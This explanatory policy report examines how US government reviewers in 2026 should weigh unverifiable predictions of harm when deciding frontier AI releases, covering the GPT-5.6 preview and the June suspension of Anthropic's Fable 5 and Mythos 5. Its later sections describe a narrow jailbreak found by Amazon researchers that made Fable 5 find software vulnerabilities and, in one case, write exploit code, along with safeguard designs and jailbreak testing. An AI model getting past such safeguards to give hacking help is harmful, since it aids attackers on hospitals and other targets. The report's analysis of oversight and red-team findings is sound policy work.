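# How government review of frontier AI model releases should treat predictions of harm that cannot be verified

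## Who reviews model releases, and with what powers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the best known were OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Some of these skills are as useful to criminals as to anyone else. For example, a model that can help an engineer find and repair a flaw in hospital software can also help an attacker find that flaw. Governments have therefore begun to examine the strongest models before the public can use them, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline days after launch. In this report, a reviewer is an official body that examines a model and advises on or decides its release.

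### What a release decision covers

A release decision covers whether a model is released, to whom, in what form and under what conditions. An order to withdraw a model already on sale is also a release decision. The form of release probably matters most, because it determines what anyone can do later about a mistake.

Developers of the leading American models usually release them through hosted access, which means the model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Because the developer keeps the model, it can monitor use, close accounts, tighten filters or switch the model off. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a typical set of safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a released model for harm. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Separate programs check the output as the model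 produces it, and in riskier cases they can pause the output while a larger model checks the conversation. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the customer's whole account. A jailbreak, meaning a way of getting help that the safeguards should withhold, has to get past all of these safeguards. Except for the refusal training, they work only because OpenAI controls the server that runs the model.

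A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. They can also train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot see or prevent this. A government can order the company to delete the file from its website, but nobody can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

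A developer can end access to a hosted model within hours. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after the government's export-control order of 12 June, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. This is only a partial remedy, because withdrawing a model doesn't remove the hacking tools people have already written with it. But a reviewer who wrongly approves a hosted model can still stop the damage from growing, which isn't possible once a model's weights have been released.

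Access can also be limited or general. A developer may first release a model to a few named customers, often security teams who use the time to repair their own systems, and open it to everyone later. It may also sell two versions at once. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public and offered Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a narrower group. Most of the American disputes of 2026 concerned forms of access between keeping a model in the laboratory and selling it to everyone.

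### The reviewers as of December 2026

The US body with the most practice reviewing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI works by agreement with developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

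Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This is sensible because testers learn what the model could do in the worst case, for an attacker who had beaten every safeguard. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to beat requires a different test.

In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise CAISI's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation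 and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it was still called CAISI during the events described below.

Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second review route, formally run by different agencies. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence service) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process uses standard tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and sets a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The voluntary framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, give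 the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. An earlier draft set the government access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not specify how long the partner stage may last or who may end it, and this omission soon mattered. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model with mediocre hacking ability but alarming capabilities in biology would fall outside it.

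Section 3 closes with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. One such authority is export control, the power to decide which technologies may go to foreigners, which the government used against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose 30 days stretched to 50 could not sue on the basis of the order.

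On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed a one-page accord with Trump, voluntarily promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the accord in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its announced job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. That job does not include approving or refusing releases.

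Administration officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors, whom they will choose and pay themselves, to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have independent board committees review compliance. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the SI Force, had said in October that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A month later, the Associated Press found that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.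 Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had not agreed on binding rules either.

The EU has stronger powers. Developers do not need approval under its AI Act before selling a general-purpose model. But since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate it, and require the developer, under threat of a fine, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and it cannot block a release.

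### The launch of GPT-5.6

The executive order got its first real test before the framework existed. The framework was due at the start of August, but OpenAI wanted to launch its new model, GPT-5.6, in June. The model came in three sizes, and Sol was the strongest. OpenAI had been showing it to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe limits.

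Two days before the launch of GPT 5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government had asked for a small preview and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying a report in The Information, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. OpenAI seems not to have known whose approval it needed, and the officials may not have known either.

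On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that these partners' participation "has been shared with the government", while Axios reported that the government had approved it. Altman's memo to staff and his remark on X favour Axios's account. In the remark, which TechCentral carried, he said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI probably worded its post diplomatically.

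CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither the department nor OpenAI responded immediately (CNA, *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) called the preview, with its individually approved partners, the first of its kind for an American frontier model.

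Strictly, a licence is a permission without which an act is unlawful, and nobody has pointed to a law that forbade OpenAI to sell GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Critics call the review licensing in practice because of what might have happened to a company that refused. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the laboratories probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She is a governance consultant who accepts pre-release review in principle, but she objects that this one had no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis beyond pressure. OpenAI also had a recent example to consider. When it launched its preview, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and The Information reported that officials had raised no objection to that release beforehand. TechTarget doubted that review would stay voluntary in practice, because companies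 that sell to federal agencies also have contracts to consider. In Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said "No law. No process. No oversight," objecting that appointees were deciding company by company who got the model.

The limited preview can reasonably be defended. It lasted under two weeks, officials supported a broad launch so long as testing turned up no new concerns, and OpenAI called the limited start the strongest path to wide availability. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames Anthropic for officials' initial nervousness. He says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". That is an opponent's paraphrase, but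 Anthropic had itself warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and a company that issues such a warning should expect officials to ask to see the product.

The defence shows that the restriction imposed little burden and was perhaps prudent, but it does not rebut the critics' description of it as licensing. Officials decided who could have the model first and when everyone else could have it, as a licensing authority does. But OpenAI did not get the criteria published in advance, the deadline for a decision, or the written reasons that an ordinary licensing law provides.

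Judging by public accounts, the government seems to have exerted less control over later launches. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it gave the model first to vetted security experts through its own Fairwind Program and said that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented the phased approach as necessary for safety at this level of capability. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wide release would come only after testing with US agencies and a small pool of partners. Neither outlet mentions officials choosing Google's testers, but OpenAI's June post also did not mention that officials were choosing OpenAI's customers. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September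 flagship, went through the same steps. Because the White House decided to keep the finished framework secret, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company chose to delay a release or an official asked it to.

### Decisions, appeals and courts

A company can in principle challenge the outcome of a review in two different ways. Both start with an agency decision, in which officials apply a law to a particular case, for example by ordering a developer to stop supplying a model to foreign nationals. In an administrative appeal, the company asks a more senior official or a separate board within the executive branch to reconsider the decision. The reviewer can often re-examine everything, including the facts, and reach a different answer. Not every law provides for such an appeal.

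Courts review the agency's decision from outside the executive. A judge decides whether the agency had legal authority to act, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its reasons and evidence can support what it did. She does not decide whether she would have released the model herself. If the decision fails any of these tests, she will usually set it aside and send the matter back to the agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons.

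American courts generally review an agency's action only once it is final and has legal consequences, so a telephone call that leads a company to change its plans is hard to challenge in court. OpenAI's preview also ended after thirteen days, sooner than most courts would reach a judgment. The export-control order against Anthropic was harsher than the request to OpenAI, but it at least gave the company a formal action to challenge.

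Even a reviewer with clear powers and a sound procedure would have to judge risks that testing cannot settle, as OpenAI's account of its tests on Sol shows. The model had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, the code behind widely used web browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level of its own risk scale. The company had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a standard AI processor, in an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many situations. It still conceded that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave that uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

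A government reviewer is in the same position, but usually knows less about the model. It can measure what the model does in a test, but to refuse release it normally needs a harm prediction, which is a claim that release would cause a stated serious harm or make it more likely. Whether the claim is true depends on what strangers do with the model over the following months and how well their targets defend themselves. Often nobody can gather evidence that would confirm or refute it before the decision is due. What should a reviewer do when its main reason for refusing release is a prediction it cannot check?

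## What makes a prediction of harm unverifiable

A harm prediction is unverifiable if nobody can confirm or refute it before the decision is due. Under the June executive order, the government gets a model for up to 30 days, so a claim that takes a year of observation to settle is unverifiable for that review.

A prediction of harm is unverifiable if a reviewer cannot find out in time whether it is true. People sometimes call a prediction unverifiable when they mean that it is false, but an unverifiable prediction can still come true, since its truth depends on what happens after release.

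A vague prediction is also hard to check, but only because of its wording. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that forecasts built on words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify. The forecaster can fix this by naming the harm, the victims and the period. The prediction "within a year of release, criminals will use this model to shut down a large hospital network for more than a day" is clear, but nobody can check it before release.

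A prediction about a very rare event may be easy to support. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Nobody can watch for that long, but engineers can test the parts and calculate how often they will fail together.

Finally, a prediction may be merely untested, when someone could run a decisive test before the deadline but hasn't. Whether a particular jailbreak works on a particular model is usually a question of this kind. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg discussed harder cases, which he called "trans-scientific" because they are questions of fact that scientists can state but cannot answer. He thought scientists have a different role when they advise on such questions than when they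 can give a definite answer. A published reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection matters here because a reviewer who lacks only a test should run it.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between known and unknown odds in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot say which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many will and can set a premium. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form such a group. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer will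 make an estimate, and may even say how confident he is in it, but he has no records of near-identical factories to check it against.

Putting a number on an uncertainty does not make it a risk in Knight's sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and reports average probabilities of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 for a list of AI dangers, each with a 95% confidence interval. These probabilities are what Knight called estimates. An insurer can calculate how often a harm occurs from a group of past cases, but no such group exists for AI catastrophes. The confidence intervals measure only how precisely the survey captured expert opinion.

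Knight thought the difference between measurable and unmeasurable odds was one of degree, since nothing is so unusual that it resembles nothing else. He also held that the difference doesn't matter in practice to someone facing a single isolated case, who has to act on his best estimate either way. A reviewer therefore can't avoid a decision by saying the odds are unknown. But reviewers rarely face just one case, and when there are several, Knight's partial remedy is to judge forecasters by how their earlier predictions turned out.

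### Why a forecast may resist checking

The most familiar obstacle to verifying a prediction of harm is that the predicted event has no precedent. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had kept a related model, Mythos Preview, from the public. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company said that Mythos Preview could find severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser". If so, no earlier release could show what the public would do with a model of that class, or how well Fable 5's added safeguards would hold. This problem slowly eases as similar models come out and people see what follows. Better access to the model doesn't solve it, because the missing evidence is about the outside world.

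In other cases, only release can settle whether a prediction is right. Before Meta released Llama 3, a US-commissioned report covered by The Decoder proposed banning open releases of powerful models, which would have covered Meta's planned release of a model at about the level of GPT-4. Testers could examine Llama 3 in a laboratory, but the fear concerned what anyone in the world might do after modifying it. MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024), from a group that argues for strict controls, says that wide experimentation with published weights may unlock capabilities nobody expected. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers of such models may become clear only after a major misuse. More time and access before release would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. With a hosted model, the developer can try a small release first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, although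 a trial with about 20 approved organisations reveals little about how criminals would use the model.

A forecast may also depend on what attackers and defenders choose to do. GPT-5.6 Sol could find browser bugs, but whether its release leads to harm depends partly on whether criminals pursue such bugs and how fast browser makers fix them, and both may change their plans once the model is out. Even past choices are hard to study. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that many organisations do not publish data on their breaches, and attackers do not report their attempts. Access to those records would improve the estimate but would not reveal decisions that attackers and defenders have yet to make.

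Some predictions of harm cannot be verified because someone is withholding the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, though the company had given similar US bodies access. Giving reviewers access solves this problem completely, and waiting helps only if it leads to access. A British minister said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others.

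Withholding evidence can also make a prediction verifiable for some people but not others. The June letter ordering Anthropic to stop exporting its models cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy them, according to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard). Both reports can be right if the letter named a danger but offered no evidence for it. Officials may have had good evidence, but the company could not assess what it had not seen. The public is often even less able to check. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review, but neither the administration nor the companies have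 to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The last obstacle is that preventing a harm removes the evidence that it would have occurred. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing fears of misuse. Sceptics such as Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wondered whether the danger was real. If no wave of hacking follows, Anthropic's supporters can credit the restriction, and sceptics can say there was never much to fear. Neither waiting longer nor testing the model can settle the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone. A comparable model from another company might supply indirect evidence, but by then defenders may have fixed the security flaws that made the first one dangerous.

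This problem undermines part of Knight's remedy. If a reviewer wrongly approves a model, later events may reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly refuses one, the predicted harm doesn't happen and the refusal looks like a success. A reviewer's refusals will therefore tend to look better than they were, and a long period without harm after them doesn't prove good judgment.

### Breaking a forecast into links

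Most forecasts of harm are chains of smaller claims, some of which can be checked even when the whole forecast can't. Murray and colleagues quote a simple version from earlier work that multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Their own method splits an attack into finer steps.

This example is illustrative, and its figures don't come from any real model. The prediction is that someone will use a hosted model to shut down a large hospital network within a year of the model's release.

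| Link | Probability, given the links above | Product so far | Can tests before release settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 0.9 | 90% | Largely |
| Someone bypasses its safeguards | 0.5 | 45% | Partly: testers can find a jailbreak but cannot prove that none exists |
| A capable actor tries the attack | 0.3 | 13.5% | No |
| The attempt succeeds against the hospital's defences | 0.1 | 1.35% | No, though trials on simulated networks help |
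| The harm would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.675% | Partly: testers can check whether other available models give the same help |

The product is about 0.7%, or 1 in 150. If the chance of success against the hospital's defences is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the product doubles to 1.35%. Few people could say with confidence whether 0.1 or 0.2 is right, so the result depends heavily on a probability that tests cannot settle.

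The links that tests can settle still matter, mainly because the results can show that the forecast is improbable. If testers prove that the model has the capability, the first figure rises from 0.9 to 1, but the other links remain as doubtful as before and the product only reaches 0.75%. If they find that the model almost certainly lacks the capability, the first figure falls to 0.1 and the product drops to 0.075%. The product can never be larger than the smallest figure, so one strong negative result is enough to make the whole prediction improbable.

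Each figure is conditional on the links before it. The 0.1 is the chance of success given that the model can do the work, someone has got past the safeguards, and a capable actor has tried. The success rate of hackers in general would probably be too low here, because people who can beat the safeguards are likely to be good at the rest of the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by tying the estimates for different steps to the same model's test scores. The 0.5 for the last link should likewise be based on evidence about the particular attack in the forecast. Anthropic argued in June that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak, but this is evidence only about those flaws.

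A single figure such as 0.7% also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a best guess and for the lowest and highest plausible values. Suppose that in the hospital example the chance that a capable actor tries could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.3, and the chance that the harm would not have happened anyway from 0.2 to 0.8. With the first two links fixed, the product runs from about one in 5,600 to about one in 15. Those extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction, so the true value probably lies well between them. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" in forecasts of AI catastrophe when the probabilities in a chain are this uncertain. A few very high possibilities can pull the average far above the most likely value.

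Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a forecast into a chain of finer steps makes each step easier to estimate but inevitably misses some routes to harm. The 0.7% covers one route. If a reviewer has overlooked another, the total is too low, and checking the listed links more carefully will not reveal the omission.

### The argument for giving it no weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for ignoring unverifiable forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They criticize forecasts of human extinction but accept that forecasting more ordinary milestones can be useful. Applying their argument to release decisions therefore takes it beyond its original scope, where some of its premises hold up better than others.

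They begin by arguing that there is no group of similar past events from which to calculate the odds. This is plainly right about extinction but only partly right about many release forecasts, because criminals were attacking hospitals and banks long before they had AI. Murray and colleagues start from that history, estimate the harm that attackers do without AI, and then ask how much a model would add. To check these starting estimates, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. One expert is a small test, but he could hardly have spotted the changes if the numbers were arbitrary.

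Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no dependable theory can make up for the missing evidence. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, though nobody has ever seen one, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour of attackers. This premise is true even if the forecast is broken into separate steps.

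Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest premise is that nobody can identify good forecasters of rare events from their records. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. This is a problem for anyone who cites a good record to support a forecast of a 0.7% chance of disaster. It is much less of a problem for forecasts of the individual links in a chain of events leading to disaster, because their probabilities are far less extreme. For example, someone who regularly predicts whether outsiders will jailbreak a new model within a month could build a meaningful record in a few years.

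They also suspect that the forecasts are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects evidence of errors in the other direction. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were far too low. This undermines the idea that AI forecasts always exaggerate, but it concerns capability, which is only the first step toward harm. A forecaster can underestimate what a model will be able to do and still overestimate the harm that people will do with it, so the direction of the bias in harm forecasts is unknown.

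The final, political premise is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a guess is not a reason. This seems correct, but it supports requiring officials to explain a forecast, which they can do by stating its links and the evidence for each. It does not show that an explained forecast is worthless.

Even if every premise held, it would not follow that forecasts of harm deserve zero weight. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the blog was called AI Snake Oil, replied that if such forecasts are too unreliable to use, then so is the confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary. A defender can answer that letting people act until someone shows a danger is a rule about liberty and does not assume that the danger is zero. This is a good answer, but it shifts the argument to who has the burden of proof and gives up the claim that the forecast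 tells us nothing.

### The argument for full precaution

The opposite argument is that a developer should not release a model if nobody can rule out a catastrophe. It rightly starts from the severity of the possible harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as unclear but growing, and says that some experts expect such dangers within months while others expect them decades from now. A reviewer can't dismiss a danger when informed people disagree this much about it.

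The next premise is that mistakes are irreversible. A columnist at Semafor compares AI with early aviation, which became safe over decades as people learned from accidents. If the worst fears about losing control of AI are right, he writes, this is the first technology with which "we can’t afford to learn that way". The premise is true for published weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) confirms. It is much weaker for a hosted model, which can be switched off, although that would not undo a death or recall a pathogen someone had already made.

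The fact that nobody can rule out a harm is not sufficient reason to block a release. Nobody can rule out catastrophe for any highly capable model, so this standard would block all of them and give reviewers no way to distinguish a dangerous release from a fairly safe one. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed missing safety evidence before release and weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Developers can meet a duty to produce evidence, but not a duty to prove that no disaster will ever follow.

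Full precaution also assumes that withholding a model is safe. That prediction is often unverifiable too, because a model kept from attackers may also be kept from people who would have used it to repair hospital software. If a possible catastrophe is enough to forbid release, it is also enough to forbid withholding, so the rule contradicts itself. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment should make a person believe in God. Once the imagined loss is large enough, its probability stops mattering, and the decision depends on who describes the worst disaster.

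An irreversible release can still justify waiting when better evidence is on the way. The California report reaches a similar conclusion from the experts' disagreement and recommends exploring policies that generate evidence. Waiting for evidence makes sense when a test is missing or a reviewer lacks access. It makes much less sense when the forecast depends on what attackers will decide after release, since another month of laboratory testing will not reveal that. A delay with no end date becomes a refusal, and reviewers will similarly lack evidence about whether it prevented any harm.

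## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models that were already on sale, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and set no end date. It did so because officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models, a prediction they could not fully check. Officials acted about a day after hearing that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and they withdrew the order 18 days later. The government and Anthropic still disagree about much of what happened, and officials gave most of their account anonymously.

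### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day it gave Mythos 5 to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably turn up.

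It is unclear whether officials approved the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said only that the government had been told and did not object. No rule required approval, so officials who did not object may not have thought they were approving anything.

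Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of a dispute over Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get the model, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials already wanted export controls before the jailbreak gave them a reason to impose them.

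Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities when its safeguards should have stopped it. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had first mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. A person quoted in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

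Senior officials met on Friday morning and then telephoned Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

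### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Trump adviser David Sacks gave the officials' version on X, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had insisted from the start that "this is not a real issue".

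People close to Anthropic deny this. They say officials called at about 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and cited a national security threat without describing it. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived, which leaves time for the long argument officials describe. According to Politico, Amodei joined three calls, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei probably declined to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon, but it is much less clear whether he also refused to repair it.

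Anthropic also knew more than its complaint about missing details suggests. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and Amodei knew enough to argue on the calls that it was narrow. But officials do not seem to have explained why they thought the jailbreak was dangerous, and he needed that explanation to answer them.

Much of the officials' case is about Anthropic's attitude. One official told Fox Business that the company's response had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A developer's attitude is relevant to whether it will fix the next fault promptly, and so to whether a voluntary fix is a realistic alternative to an order. But it is not evidence that a foreign intelligence service would use the model.

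### What the jailbreak showed

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported the much more serious claim that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would make it close to a universal jailbreak. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The NSA has not publicly confirmed this or released any finding. It may have found only that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not deny, and not whether it gave access to anything dangerous.

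Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had given the researchers the sort of help that defenders need. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she was not a neutral choice of witness, but her opinion was based on reading it.

On 14 June, security executives and experts sent an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. A Reuters report on iTnews counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* counted more than 120 and says they also wanted a new process for assessing AI risk. It is unclear how many signatories had seen Amazon's report. The letter shows that many security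 professionals thought the order was a mistake, but it does not independently confirm that the jailbreak was harmless.

On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had in one case also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's first statement had mentioned only that the model found vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the disclosure adds little to the officials' case. But Anthropic ran these tests while its most valuable products were suspended, so an independent tester should repeat them.

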